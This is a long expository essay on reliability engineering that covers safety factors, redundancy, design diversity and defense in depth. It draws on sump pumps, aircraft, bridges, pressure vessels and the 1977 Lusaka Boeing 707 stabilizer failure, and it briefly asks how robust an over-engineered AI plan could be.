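# Safety factors, redundancy and design diversity in engineering reliability

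## Margin, redundancy, diversity and defense in depth

Reliability engineering is the study of how structures and machines fail, and how to design them to fail less often or do less harm when they do. It relies mainly on four methods. Margin means giving a part more capacity than it should need. Redundancy means installing more parts than the job requires, so that some can fail without loss of the function. Design diversity means making those parts to different designs, so that one mistake does not affect them all. Defense in depth means arranging layers of protection so that each should work if the earlier ones fail. Bridges, airliners and nuclear plants combine the four in different proportions.

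Engineers have also learned that these methods can fail, especially when one cause disables several duplicates at once. An AI system might over-engineer a plan in the same way, with wide margins, spare copies, varied means and several layers of fallbacks. How robust could such a plan be, given these limits?

### Four methods in one basement

Many houses drain the ground around their foundations into a sump, a pit in the basement floor, and an electric pump lifts the water outdoors. *Sump Pump Backup Systems*, a guide for homeowners from the City of Ann Arbor, Michigan, lists causes of pump failure that include loss of power, a stuck float switch (the float turns the pump on as the water rises), a burnt-out motor, debris, a frozen discharge pipe, and more water than the pump can lift.

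A larger pump is the simplest precaution. According to Ann Arbor's figures, a one-third-horsepower pump moves about 30 gallons a minute and a half-horsepower pump about 60. An owner who expects to need at most 30 gallons a minute and buys the larger pump has a safety factor of 2. For a structure, the safety factor is the ratio of the load it must survive to the greatest load expected in service. *White Paper on Factors of Safety* (Raju, Stadler and colleagues, 2012), written for NASA, calls these the ultimate load and the limit load. Margin is a broader term for any capacity beyond the expected need, including reserves that aren't stated as a ratio, such as the minimum distance between aircraft in flight.

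Margin allows for variation in loads and materials, such as a storm that brings more water than usual or a pump that delivers less than its rated flow. To replace the safety factor with a probability calculation, an engineer would need to know how loads and strengths are distributed. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, explains why this is often impossible. Test data on a material are often too sparse to distinguish between candidate distributions, such as a gamma and a lognormal. The two curves nearly agree in the middle but can differ greatly in the tails, where failures occur.

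Sources disagree about what else a safety factor covers. Hansson, following standard accounts of structural mechanics, lists higher loads than foreseen, worse materials, imperfect theory of how the part fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Raju and colleagues deny that the factor is there for uncertain external loads, major variation in materials or a poor understanding of failure modes. Part of the disagreement may come from where engineers account for uncertainty about loads. The limit load is already the maximum expected load, so an engineer can include that uncertainty in the estimate before applying the factor. The rest looks like a real disagreement about what the factor is for. Extra strength helps against any unexpected increase in load or loss of strength, even one it wasn't sized for. It doesn't help against other surprises, such as a power failure that stops a 60-gallon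 pump.

To guard against random breakdown, an owner can install a second, identical pump slightly higher in the pit, so that it starts only if the water rises above the level the main pump should maintain. Motors burn out and floats stick independently, so both pumps should seldom fail in the same storm. The City of Ann Arbor rates the arrangement as highly reliable, "provided power is available". But according to North Dakota State University Extension's guide *Electric Backup Sump Pumps for Houses* (2021), loss of utility power is the most common reason for a pump to stop, and it often happens during thunderstorms and floods, when the pump is needed most. Ann Arbor passes on the industry's advice to give the second pump its own circuit and discharge pipe. A separate circuit helps if a breaker trips, but not in a blackout.

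Identical pumps also share a design. If their float switch is designed in a way that makes it jam in silty water, it will jam in both. *Fault-Tolerant Avionics* (Hitt and Mulcare, 2001), a handbook chapter on aircraft electronics, distinguishes component faults from design faults. Component faults are often predictable because engineers know roughly how parts wear out, whereas design faults are unpredictable and produce errors that nobody anticipated. Duplicate hardware copes with worn parts, but for design faults Hitt and Mulcare turn to dissimilar redundancy, aviation's name for design diversity, in which different computers calculate what should be the same output. They cite a design error in the arithmetic unit of a widely used microprocessor. If several copies of such a chip checked one another's results, they would all produce the same wrong answer and the check would not detect it.

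For the basement, diversity means a second pump of another make on another power supply, which removes some shared failures but adds new ones. The popular choice is a battery-powered pump, which works in a blackout but is usually weaker, averaging 10 gallons a minute by Ann Arbor's figures. In an NDSU Extension bench test, a 40-ampere-hour battery ran one for less than four hours of continuous pumping. In the typical installation it also discharges into the main pump's pipe, so ice in that pipe stops both. A pump driven by city water pressure differs more from the main pump, since it needs no electricity. However, it uses about two gallons of drinking water for every gallon it lifts, and if its float sticks in the "on" position, the owner may not notice until the water bill arrives.

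An alarm and a floor drain back up the pumps. A high-water alarm, which can cost as little as ten dollars, gives the owner time to act, and the drain carries off some of the water that spills over. Both can work whatever stopped the pumps, which is why layers suit failures nobody foresaw. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes defense in depth as consecutive and independent levels of protection, all of which would have to fail before harm could reach people or the environment. It considers their independent effectiveness necessary. A basement alarm can easily fall short of this, because many models rely on a battery in a power cut and, if the battery is dead, fail at the same time as the pump.

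Hansson argues that a layer of protection can be worth adding even when calculations show it to be unnecessary. The *Titanic* had sixteen watertight compartments and could float with four of them flooded, and because people believed she was unsinkable, she carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder who offers a convincing plan for an unsinkable boat, supported by a risk analysis, on which lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. He thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and it is hard to see how a calculation could allow for the possibility of its own error. He finds similar reasoning in Sweden's planned repository for nuclear waste, where a copper canister, a layer of clay and deep rock back one another up, although the usual standards of risk analysis would not require all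 three. The argument is persuasive for the first set of lifeboats, but it is less clear where it stops, because one could say the same about a second set, and every layer costs money and needs upkeep.

Engineers often combine these methods. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, advises in *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on the safety of airliner systems, that one technique alone is seldom adequate and a designer usually needs two or more. But protective devices can also interfere with each other. NDSU Extension warns in *Sump Pump Questions* against putting a ground fault interrupter, a switch that protects people from electric shock, on the pump's circuit, because lightning has tripped such switches during downpours and basements have flooded as a result. Sometimes there is an easier solution. Ann Arbor asks homeowners whether they could store their belongings off the floor and risk a few inches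 of water. Hansson would call this inherently safe design, which he puts ahead of the other methods because it removes the hazard instead of guarding against it.

### Series, parallel and independence

Engineers use two basic arrangements, series and parallel, to describe how a system depends on its parts. A series system works only if every part works, while a parallel system needs only one working part. The terms refer to logic, not physical layout, so a pump, its float switch, its pipe and its power supply are in series wherever they are located.

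The arithmetic is short. Write R for the reliability of a part, the probability that it works when needed. For n parts in series,

R(system) = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

and for n parts in parallel, where all must fail before the system does,

1 − R(system) = (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × … × (1 − Rₙ).

The US Department of Defense traces what was probably the first reliability model to the team behind Germany's V-1 missile in the Second World War. Course material from Auburn University uses the four tires of a car to illustrate the series rule, which multiplies the reliabilities of parts that must all work. If each tire has a 0.995 chance of lasting a 500-mile trip, all four last with a probability of about 0.98. Reliability falls as the chain gets longer, and ten parts at 0.99 each give 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If only one of two such parts has to work, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,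 so adding the second part appears to cut the risk of failure a hundredfold.

That second figure assumes independence, as does the parallel rule in the textbook chapter *Hazard Risk Assessment Calculations*. Two parts are independent if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. The probability that A and B both fail is the probability that A fails times the probability that B fails *given that A has failed*. The product is 0.0001 only if this last probability is still 0.01. If the second pump fails half the time when the first has failed, the product is 0.005, which is fifty times as large.

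Suppose, as an extreme case, that two pumps fail only in the one storm in a hundred that cuts the power to both. Each pump then fails in one storm in a hundred, and so does the pair, so the second pump adds no protection. Studying either pump alone would not reveal the problem. Engineers call the loss of two or more redundant components to one shared cause a common-cause failure.

The series figure is much less sensitive to dependence between failures. A chain of ten parts, each with a reliability of 0.99, has a reliability between 0.90 (if no two failures ever coincide) and 0.99 (if all of them always do). Independence gives a value close to the bottom of that range, so when failures cluster, as they usually do, an engineer who assumes independence will underestimate the chain's reliability. For the parallel pair, the same mistake makes the system look up to a hundred times safer than it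 is.

Most real systems combine series and parallel arrangements. Suppose each pump and each power supply fails with a probability of 0.01. One pump on one supply then fails with a probability of about 0.02. Adding a second pump on the same supply lowers this to about 0.01, but more pumps cannot lower it further because the supply is still in series with all of them. Two pumps on separate supplies both fail with a probability of only about 0.0004, if the supplies are independent. The parallel rule also applies only if either part can carry the whole load. A battery pump that lifts 10 gallons a minute cannot replace the main pump when 30 gallons a minute are flowing in.

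The FAA defines redundancy as the presence of more than one *independent* means of performing a function, and it counts any set of failures that "cannot be shown to be independent from each other" as a single failure. The designer therefore has to show that the failures are independent. Two pumps on the same household electricity supply would both stop in a blackout, so their failures would count as one.

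### What each kind of evidence can show

If two parts are each 0.99 reliable and fail independently, the probability that both fail is exactly 0.0001, but arithmetic cannot show that two real pumps fail independently. The FAA generally does not consider a quantitative analysis enough on its own to show that a failure is "extremely improbable", which it defines as a probability of around one in a billion or less per flight hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can check such a figure by observing one airplane.

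Design codes, the rules that regulators and professional bodies set, are based on long practice. Raju and colleagues acknowledge that the safety factor rests on engineering judgment and experience. A code can therefore show which factor has worked well with familiar materials and methods, but not how much of that factor was necessary, since a bridge that stands might have stood with less steel. Codes are also a weak guide to new kinds of structures.

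Experimenters can isolate the effect of one cause. Engineers at NDSU Extension pumped water with batteries of three sizes under the same conditions until the flow stopped, which showed how running time grows with capacity. They did not test the 120-ampere-hour size, but estimated from a straight line through the other results that it would pump continuously for eleven hours. Every experiment requires some inference like this from test conditions to conditions of use. The difference between the two is greater when people write programs for a study and the results are applied to software that flies an aircraft.

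Operating records cover actual service, including weather and neglect, so they include causes that no modeler thought of. However, redundant parts seldom fail together, so even a large fleet may yield only a handful of cases, and the count depends on whether the person who filled in the log recognized a shared cause. Accident investigators also have few cases, but they examine each one in detail and can trace, step by step, how a single cause got past every backup. They cannot determine how often this happens. Reports of lightning shutting off sump pumps prove that lightning can do this, but they don't establish how many pumps ran through the same storms without trouble.

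Studies of organizations examine the people who build, run and pay for the systems. Hansson mentions that drivers have gone faster, or braked later, in cars with better brakes, and the *Titanic* sailed with too few lifeboats because people trusted her hull. Failure rates for brakes or hulls would not reveal this behavior. Researchers study it mostly through interviews, observation and case histories. Two scholars may interpret this evidence differently, so the research is better at identifying a mechanism than at measuring how strong its effect is.

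## Why safety factors differ between aircraft, bridges and pressure vessels

An airliner's wing must carry 1.5 times the greatest load engineers expect it to meet. The most widely used American rules for steel pressure vessels set the factor at 3.5. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give 3 for nuclear components and 5 for heating boilers. The size of the factor isn't a direct measure of safety, since heating boilers aren't considered safer than reactor vessels. According to the notes, heating boilers need a larger factor because they get fewer quality checks. Each factor means little without its assumptions about loads, materials, testing and upkeep.

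### Aircraft and spacecraft

The US rules for airliners, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), set separate requirements for the limit load and the ultimate load, which is 1.5 times the limit load unless a rule specifies otherwise. Up to the limit load, the structure must not suffer harmful permanent deformation or bend so far that it interferes with safe operation. At the ultimate load, it may bend permanently but must hold for at least three seconds without failing. The manufacturer must prove this for every critical loading condition, and may rely on analysis alone only for kinds of structure where experience has shown the analysis to be reliable.

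The factor of 1.5 for aircraft came from experience with existing airplanes. According to Zipay, Modlin and Larsen's *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, American designers of military aircraft in the early 1920s worked from specified loads for three situations: the start of recovery from a dive, the final pull-up, and inverted flight. The factor of safety was nominally 2.0. The US Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail, and made it a formal design requirement in March 1934. This single figure replaced load factors that had varied with each type of airplane. Modlin and Zipay (2014) acknowledge in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* that nobody could justify it statistically at the time. The Air Corps knew only that existing airplanes with an inferred factor of 1.5 were flying safely.

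Raju and colleagues trace the aircraft safety factor of 1.5 to an aluminum alloy called 17ST, but Zipay and colleagues list a version of this explanation as a misconception. Raju and colleagues put the alloy's breaking strength at 1.5 times its yield strength, the stress at which it starts to deform permanently. A part made of such an alloy that just avoids yielding at limit load will break at 1.5 times that load. Zipay and colleagues point out that the Air Corps had already adopted 1.5 for tails before it began to use 24ST, an alloy whose ratio was close to 1.5. Their table of early aircraft materials, from a 1940 handbook, gives a ratio of 1.72 for ordinary 17ST sheet and ratios from 1.25 to 1.85 for the other entries. These ratios count against the aluminum explanation, though Zipay and colleagues accept that 24ST gave the figure some support once it came into use.

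Spacecraft often have a safety factor of 1.4. Air Force engineers chose it for the booster of the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a planned spaceplane. They meant it to be used with a factor of 1.1 against yielding, but NASA's programs later accepted 1.4 with no extra margin against yielding. To make up for the lower factor, engineers controlled the loads more closely. They updated the ascent software on the day of launch, restricted maneuvers during re-entry, and used flight measurements to check their structural models. In the 1990s a working group from all the NASA centers settled on 1.4 as the minimum for metal structures, by what Zipay and colleagues call consensus judgment.

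NASA set even lower safety factors for the Space Shuttle's External Tank, requiring only 1.25 for steady, highly predictable loads such as weight and thrust. Where these made up at least three-quarters of the total load, it used a weighted average of 1.25 and 1.4, so a part with 80% steady loads needed a factor of 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 1.28. Raju and colleagues accept 1.25 for steady pressure in the tank because NASA had extensive flight experience, test results and manufacturing data. But they object to using well-known loads as a general justification for going below 1.4, because that was already the reason for lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4.

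Lowering an airplane's safety factor reduces its structural weight less than proportionally. Zipay and colleagues use a formula from a study of aluminum airplanes built between 1930 and 1950, in which structural weight is proportional to the safety factor raised to the power 0.604. Lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 would save about 4% of the structure's weight, and lowering it to 1.25 would save about 10%. Raising it from 1.5 to 2.0 would add about 19%, if the formula holds that far.

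Zipay and colleagues also offer a simple model of the risk, which assumes that loads are normally distributed around zero and that every airframe breaks at exactly its ultimate load. If the limit load is three standard deviations out, a factor of 1.5 puts the breaking point at 4.5 standard deviations and a factor of 1.4 puts it at 4.2. Lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 saves 4% in weight but roughly quadruples the chance that a load exceeds the strength, from about 3 in a million to 13 in a million. With a factor of 1.25, the chance is about 88 in a million. They present the model as an illustration, and the comparison between factors is more useful than the probabilities themselves.

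Airliners occasionally meet loads above their design limit. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up near Gotemba, Japan, in turbulence that imposed a gust load well above the limit. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes and survived forces of up to 5 g. Zipay and colleagues cite such cases to show what the reserve is for. We can't tell from these cases how often the reserve has saved an airplane, because nobody has counted the flights that slightly exceeded the limit and landed normally.

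A modern wing's strength can be close to the required minimum, as Airbus found when it tested the A380 in February 2006. In an earlier trial in Toulouse, Flight International reported, engineers had held the wings at limit load for about 45 minutes while they worked the spoilers and ailerons. They then raised the load toward 1.5 times the limit. ATW's *Other News* (2006) says the structure ruptured between 1.45 and 1.5, while AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?* puts the failure at 1.45, 3.3% short of the target. AINonline's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) reports that the wingtips had risen more than 24 feet by then and that both wings cracked at the same moment, between the engines.

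AINonline suggests that earlier efforts to save weight may have left the wing with no spare strength. Airbus's computer models had predicted the breaking point to within 3%, and a designer who can predict strength that well has little reason to provide more than the rules require, so in practice the actual strength ends up at or very near the legal minimum. Kingsley-Jones reported that Airbus began to strengthen finished wings while it redesigned the parts, and that, according to the company, the European regulator, EASA, had approved the approach. The repair was small, adding 30 kilograms according to a news report copied into a forum thread, *A380 modification because of the test results*. Flight International reported that Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's parent company, had ruled out a second test. The case for the strengthened wing therefore rested on analysis, checked against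 a test that the original wing had failed.

A test on a new wing also can't show how strong it will be after years of service. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2026), issued in June, warned that cracks in the mid spars of certain A380s could weaken the wing. It ordered inspections of five aircraft before their next flight and of eleven more within 25 flights. Besides the 1.5 factor, airframes depend on damage tolerance, which means that a cracked part should hold until an inspector finds the crack.

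### The same factor, different safety

To see what a factor of 1.5 is worth, an engineer needs to know how much loads and strengths vary. Let R be the strength of a part and S the load on it, both uncertain. The part fails if the gap between them, R − S, falls below zero. The average gap is the mean strength minus the mean load. If strength and load vary independently, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the gap is the square root of the sum. Dividing the average gap by its standard deviation gives the reliability index:

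β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

The reliability index, β, is the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure. If strength and load are both normally distributed, β determines the probability of failure, and a larger β means a lower probability.

Suppose the load averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the strength averages 150 with a standard deviation of 10. Then β = 50 / √(100 + 100), or about 3.5, and the probability of failure is about 0.0002. If the standard deviation of the strength is 30 instead, the average strength is still 1.5 times the average load, but β falls to 50 / √(900 + 100), or about 1.6, and the probability of failure rises to about 0.06, almost 300 times as high. To bring β back to 3.5, the engineer would have to raise the average strength to about 212, a factor of 2.1, or find a supplier whose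 material varies less.

The safety factor in this example is average strength divided by average load. Aircraft rules apply the factor to the greatest load expected in service, which is well above the average, so an airliner's 1.5 provides much more safety than the 1.5 in the example.

### Bridges

For decades American engineers designed highway bridges with a single factor, which they multiplied by the load to get the required strength. *AASHTO LRFD* (Mertz, ASPIRE, 2008) says that the code writers chose these factors subjectively. The bridges proved safe, but nobody could say how safe. Caltrans (2024), California's transportation department, criticizes the old method for treating all loads alike when some vary more than others. Engineers can predict the weight of a concrete deck much better than the weight of the trucks that will cross it.

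The current method, load and resistance factor design, gives each load its own factor and applies another to the strength:

γ₁Q₁ + γ₂Q₂ + … ≤ φR

Each Q is the effect of one load, such as the bending it causes, and γ is the factor for that load. R is the calculated strength, and φ is usually below 1 to allow for members weaker than the calculation assumes. Puckett and Steelman's *Example Factor Calibration Calculations for Platoon-Permit Loads* applies factors of 1.25 to the weight of a bridge's structure, 1.5 to the road surface and 1.75 to traffic. These raise the bending moment from 856 to 1,360 foot-kips, an overall load factor of 1.59. On a bridge where the structure's own weight made up more of the load, the overall factor would be closer to 1.25.

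The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) published the first edition of these rules in 1994, with factors chosen to give a reliability index of about 3.5. According to AASHTO (2010), that corresponds to a failure probability of 2 in 10,000 over a 75-year design life. This is about 2.7 in a million per year, or an annual index of 4.6. Because the same bridge can have an index of 3.5 or 4.6 depending on the period, indices from different codes can be compared only if they cover the same period.

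According to Mertz, analysts set the target failure probability by calculating how likely structural members were to fail in a sample of bridges designed under the previous rules. The average was about 2 in 10,000, which they adopted as the target. The new rules made safety more uniform across bridges, but the general level of safety came from factors that earlier engineers had chosen by judgment.

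Some short-span bridges had a reliability index of only 1.5, which means a failure probability of about 6 in 100 for a member, yet engineers don't consider them unsafe. If 6% of such members failed, people would notice. One explanation is that the calculation covers single members. When a girder gives way gradually, the deck can pass its load to neighboring girders, so the whole bridge is safer than its individual members. The data are also old, since the factors rest on statistics from the 1970s and early 1980s (Nowak and Iatsko, 2017, *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*). The original calibration covered only girder bridges, and in 2026 ASPIRE described a project to extend the method to segmental concrete bridges. The index works well for comparing girder bridges, but it isn't an observed failure rate.

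### Pressure vessels

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) sets the main American rules for boilers and pressure vessels. In the foreword to its 1943 pressure vessel code, ASME promised "reasonably certain protection of life and property" and a margin for deterioration in service. The present code's basic rules for pressure vessels, in Section VIII, Division 1, limit the stress in the wall to a fraction of the steel's tensile strength, the stress at which a test sample breaks. That fraction was originally 1/5, then 1/4, and is now 1/3.5.

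It is unclear why ASME first cut its safety factor for pressure vessels from 5 to 4. A common explanation is that it did so to save steel during the Second World War. But the 1943 edition of its code still limited several materials to one-fifth of their tensile strength, and a separate code that ASME and the oil industry published in 1934 already used a factor of 4. The second cut, from 4 to 3.5, took effect in 1999, after decades of progress in steelmaking, welding and inspection. *Evaluation of Design Margins for Section VIII, Div. 1 and 2* (Welding Research Council, 1998) provided the technical basis.

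The lower safety factor did not automatically apply to older vessels. In 2007, the Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board reaffirmed that owners may not recalculate an existing vessel using a higher stress than the code allowed when it was built. This rule makes sense if the lower factor depends on the materials and checks introduced with it.

ASME added Division 2 in 1968, with a safety factor of 3, as an alternative for designers willing to do more analysis. In its criteria booklet, ASME wrote that modern methods of stress analysis had made a detailed approach possible. The Welding Research Council reported proposals in a 1998 bulletin to lower the factor in stages, to as little as 1.8, and to change the design and construction rules. ASME lowered it to 2.4 in the 2007 edition. Since 2017, Division 2 has had a Class 1 with a factor of 3.0 and a Class 2 with a factor of 2.4, according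 to an abstract by Nathan Barkley on ScienceGate's *design margin* page.

In a Class 2 vessel, the yield strength often limits the allowable stress more than the factor of 2.4 on tensile strength does. *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition of the ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022) explains that the stress also may not exceed the yield strength divided by 1.5. For a steel that yields at 38,000 pounds per square inch and breaks at 70,000, Division 1 allows a stress of 70,000 / 3.5 = 20,000. In Class 2, the tensile rule would allow about 29,200, but the yield rule limits the stress to about 25,300. The wall can therefore be about a fifth thinner than in Division 1, and the real factor on tensile strength is nearly 2.8.

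The factor on tensile strength doesn't equal the margin against bursting either, because steel hardens as it stretches and the margin also depends on the vessel's shape. In the 1970s, researchers at the University of Kansas burst vessels that followed the Division 2 rules of the time. For vessels without sharp notches, analysts used this work to calculate margins from about 2.8 for a stainless steel to 3.2 for a high-strength steel. Lower and colleagues add that the code has no method for calculating burst pressure, so a designer who follows it can't work out the margin for a particular vessel.

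### What the differences reflect

Weight explains much of the difference between safety factors for aircraft and pressure vessels. Raju and colleagues found that NASA's Swift space telescope used a factor of 1.4 for tested flight hardware and 5.0 for mechanical equipment that stayed on the ground. According to Zipay and colleagues, removing a pound from a finished design cost about $10,000 on Apollo and $50,000 on the Shuttle. Making a tank on the ground heavier adds little cost beyond the price of the extra steel.

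Operators can limit some loads. When calculations in 1999 showed too little strength in the tail of the Shuttle *Columbia*, NASA changed the ascent path to avoid the critical load. It lifted the restriction after further flights provided better data. A relief valve limits the pressure in a tank. The owner of a bridge can post a weight limit but has less control over whether drivers obey it. Under the codes, engineers treat traffic and weather as loads that are not aimed at the weakest member, as an opponent's attack would be.

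An untested part usually needs a higher safety factor. Swift's untested hardware had a factor of 2.0, and NASA's Goddard center recommends 2.6 for untested structures. Raju and colleagues also favor higher factors for untested parts. Zipay and colleagues worry that engineers have come to treat 2.0 as permission to skip tests. They argue that a high factor can't make up for a brittle material or a misunderstanding of how the load travels through the structure. The two positions are compatible as long as the higher factor doesn't become the reason for not testing.

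Structures that can be inspected need less reserve. The International Space Station was to spend more than 15 years in orbit with no chance to inspect or repair its structure, so engineers made more cautious assumptions about the thickness of some parts. Materials that give warning before they fail also need less reserve. A steel girder bends before it breaks, whereas a brittle part may crack with no visible sign. NASA uses higher factors for composites than for metals. For the X-43, an experimental hypersonic aircraft, it required factors of 2.25 for metal parts and 3.0 for non-metallic ones during the phase when a carrier aircraft held the X-43.

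The consequences of failure have less effect on the safety factor than on how much checking engineers do. NASA's working group chose the same minimum of 1.4 for crewed and robotic spacecraft, because going lower saved little weight for the added risk. Nuclear components have a lower factor than heating boilers. When a failure would be disastrous, engineers tend to spend more on analysis, testing and quality control, which can justify a smaller factor.

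### Should probabilities replace safety factors?

Raju and colleagues see promise in designing directly to a target probability of failure, and recommend that NASA do more research on it. They criticize the traditional safety factor on three grounds. It came from experience instead of physics or mathematics. It doesn't measure reliability, so a designer can't tell which of two changes would help more. And parts with the same factor can differ greatly in safety, so some end up heavier than they need to be while weaker ones still determine whether the vehicle survives. The two parts in the worked example, with failure probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.06, illustrate this last problem.

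The main technical objection, raised by Hansson, concerns the tails of a distribution, and the same example shows how serious it is. If the load stays at 100 ± 10 but the limit load is set at 130, three standard deviations above the average, a part built to 1.5 times the limit load has a strength of 195 ± 10. With normal distributions, β is 6.7 and the probability of failure is about one in a hundred billion. With lognormal distributions that have the same averages and standard deviations, the probability is about one in a billion, a hundred times higher. For the weaker part, with a strength of 150 ± 10, the same change raises the probability only from 0.0002 to 0.0003. The calculated probability therefore depends more on the shape of the tails as the design gets safer, and there are hardly any data in the tails.

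Defenders of the factor also point to dangers with no known probability, such as the unknown failure mechanisms on Hansson's list. Lower and colleagues describe the factor of 2.4 for pressure vessels partly as an allowance for uncertainties in materials, loads, welding and design that are hard to quantify. Zipay and colleagues reject this reasoning for aircraft. In their view, the factor covers accidental loads above the limit, the bending that comes with them, and small differences in the thickness of parts. They say it doesn't cover faulty analysis or misdrilled holes, though it may save a badly made part by luck.

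Zipay and colleagues are right that a designer should not count on reserve strength to cover a known mistake, because that reserve is then no longer available when a gust arrives. But a designer who trims a part to meet a calculated failure probability also gives up whatever protection the extra strength gave against unknown errors. The calculation won't show this loss because it doesn't include those errors. The loss matters more when a larger share of failures comes from mistakes and surprises rather than ordinary variation in loads and materials. If mistakes cause most failures, a calculated probability of one in a billion is far too low.

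Bridge engineers compromise by setting their safety target from an analysis of older bridges, so new designs keep roughly the same reserve on average, including whatever part of it guarded against errors nobody listed. NASA did something similar with the External Tank, whose contract allowed lower factors where data on loads and strengths were sufficient to establish the tank's integrity "on a probability basis". This compromise works for familiar structures, but a new type of structure has no predecessors to calibrate against, and Raju and colleagues warn that engineers can't simply extrapolate a factor beyond the experience it came from. Mertz concludes in ASPIRE that even for ordinary highway bridges, after 75 years of AASHTO rules, the level of safety is "still relatively subjective".

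## Fail-safe, fail-operational and gracefully degrading designs

Some parts will eventually break whatever the safety factor, so the designer also has to decide what the system should do when that happens. The choice depends largely on whether the system has a safe state it can enter. A train with a fault can stop on the track, but an airliner in flight has to keep flying with whatever still works.

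A fail-safe system enters a harmless state when something fails, while a fail-operational system keeps performing its full function. A system that degrades gracefully loses functions in steps as failures accumulate. For airframes, which have no harmless state in the air, "fail-safe" means that the structure survives the loss of one member.

### The automatic air brake

In the earliest air brakes, the driver sent compressed air down a pipe to press the brake shoes against the wheels. If a hose burst or the train broke in two, the air escaped and the brakes stopped working. In the automatic air brake, which George Westinghouse introduced in the 1870s, these faults apply the brakes instead. Each car carries an auxiliary reservoir of compressed air, which the locomotive fills through a brake pipe running the length of the train. According to *Principal Parts Of The Automatic Brake*, from a US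 Army manual, the brakes apply when the pressure in the pipe falls below the pressure in the reservoirs. A valve on each car then lets reservoir air into a cylinder, whose piston works the levers that push the shoes against the wheels.

The driver slows the train by letting air out of the brake pipe. A burst hose or a broken coupling also lets the air out, so the brakes apply without anyone having to notice the failure, and on both halves if the train has divided. However, a leaking hose can also stop a train that is otherwise fit to run. The brakes also rely on air stored in reservoirs. If the reservoirs have leaked empty, a loss of pressure in the pipe has no effect, so crews set hand brakes on parked trains.

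### The Boeing 707 at Lusaka

On May 14, 1977, a Boeing 707 freighter operated by Dan-Air was approaching Lusaka, Zambia, in good weather when it lost its right horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that pushes down to keep the nose up. The aircraft dived into the ground from about 800 feet, killing all six people on board. *Aircraft Accident Report No. 9/78* (Wilkinson, 1979), the British investigation, traced the accident to a crack in a structure that was meant to survive cracking.

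The stabilizer's main beam, the rear spar, had thick strips called chords along its top and bottom edges. The earlier 707-100 had only these two, but for the larger tail of the 300 series, Boeing added a third at mid-height to take over if the top one broke. Bending neither stretches nor squeezes the beam at that height, and the chord's attachment pin fitted loosely, so the chord carried no load in normal flight and would not fatigue before it was needed.

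Flight tests then showed that the new tail twisted too easily, so Boeing replaced part of its aluminum top skin with stainless steel. The stiffer skin made the stabilizer stronger against a single heavy load, but it put more force on the fasteners along the top chord and so made the chord weaker against repeated loads. A crack began at the eleventh fastener hole and grew for about 7,200 flights until the chord broke. The aircraft probably made up to 100 more flights with the backup carrying the load before the backup broke too.

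Nobody found the crack in time. Inspectors had almost no chance of seeing a partial crack of this kind with the naked eye unless they knew exactly where to look. The inspection plan relied on the chord breaking completely and the gap opening wide enough to notice. Boeing recommended the relevant check every 1,800 flying hours, which was about 480 flights at this aircraft's rate of use, so the backup had to last for up to 480 flights after the chord broke. It lasted for 100 at most. The top chord was still in one piece at the last check, 176 landings before the crash.

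The backup was also weaker than Boeing had calculated. The analysis assumed that the top part of the spar would carry no load once the top chord had broken. When Boeing cut the chord of another stabilizer after the accident, about 30% of the bending load passed back up into the remaining stub. This pulled the middle chord sideways, across the grain of the metal, the direction in which it was weakest. The spar failed at a load about 35% above the best estimate for a steady approach, and the pilot could have exceeded that failure load by pulling the nose up.

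Boeing had tested the backup on the 100 series but relied on calculations for the 300 series, as the rules allowed. The older tail had cracked in fatigue tests only after 240,000 simulated flights, whereas the Lusaka aircraft had made 16,723 landings. The FAA's *Boeing 707-300*, a case study of the accident, attributes the decision not to repeat the tests to a belief that the designs were similar enough. Inspectors later found cracks in the same chord on 38 of the 521 aircraft with this tail, about 7%.

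Wilkinson points out that a structure with one backup is fail-safe only while its main member is intact. Once that member breaks, the backup carries the load alone, and inspectors must find the break and have it repaired before the backup weakens too. Suppose a backup under load has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each flight. If inspectors find the broken member within 10 flights, the chance of losing both is about 1%. If they take 500 flights, it is about 39%, and fatigue would make it higher. Either better inspection or a stronger backup might have saved the Lusaka aircraft.

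### Inspecting for cracks

The FAA was already reconsidering its fatigue rules, and its case study says many consider the accident the final catalyst for change. In December 1978 the agency began to require damage tolerance in new airliner designs. FAA's *Discussion of the Differences Between Fail-Safe and Damage Tolerant Philosophies* explains that the older fail-safe approach assumed a broken member would be obvious during a general inspection and repaired very soon. Under damage tolerance, engineers plan inspections around how cracks grow in each part.

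Engineers start with the smallest crack that the chosen inspection method can find, then determine how large it can grow before the part can no longer carry the required load. Tests and analysis show how many flights that growth takes. If it takes 3,000, an inspection every 1,000 flights gives inspectors about three chances to find the crack.

After Lusaka, the FAA first ordered a visual inspection of the 707's top chord. Within two months it required eddy-current testing, which uses electric currents in the metal to reveal cracks too fine to see, and it soon required a repeat every 375 flights. For much of its life the Lusaka crack had grown by a millimeter every 125 flights, a rate that would add 3 millimeters between inspections. But the crack also grew about 21 millimeters inside the metal in a single flight, which an average growth rate would not predict. In 1979 the FAA also required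 the addition of a fourth chord.

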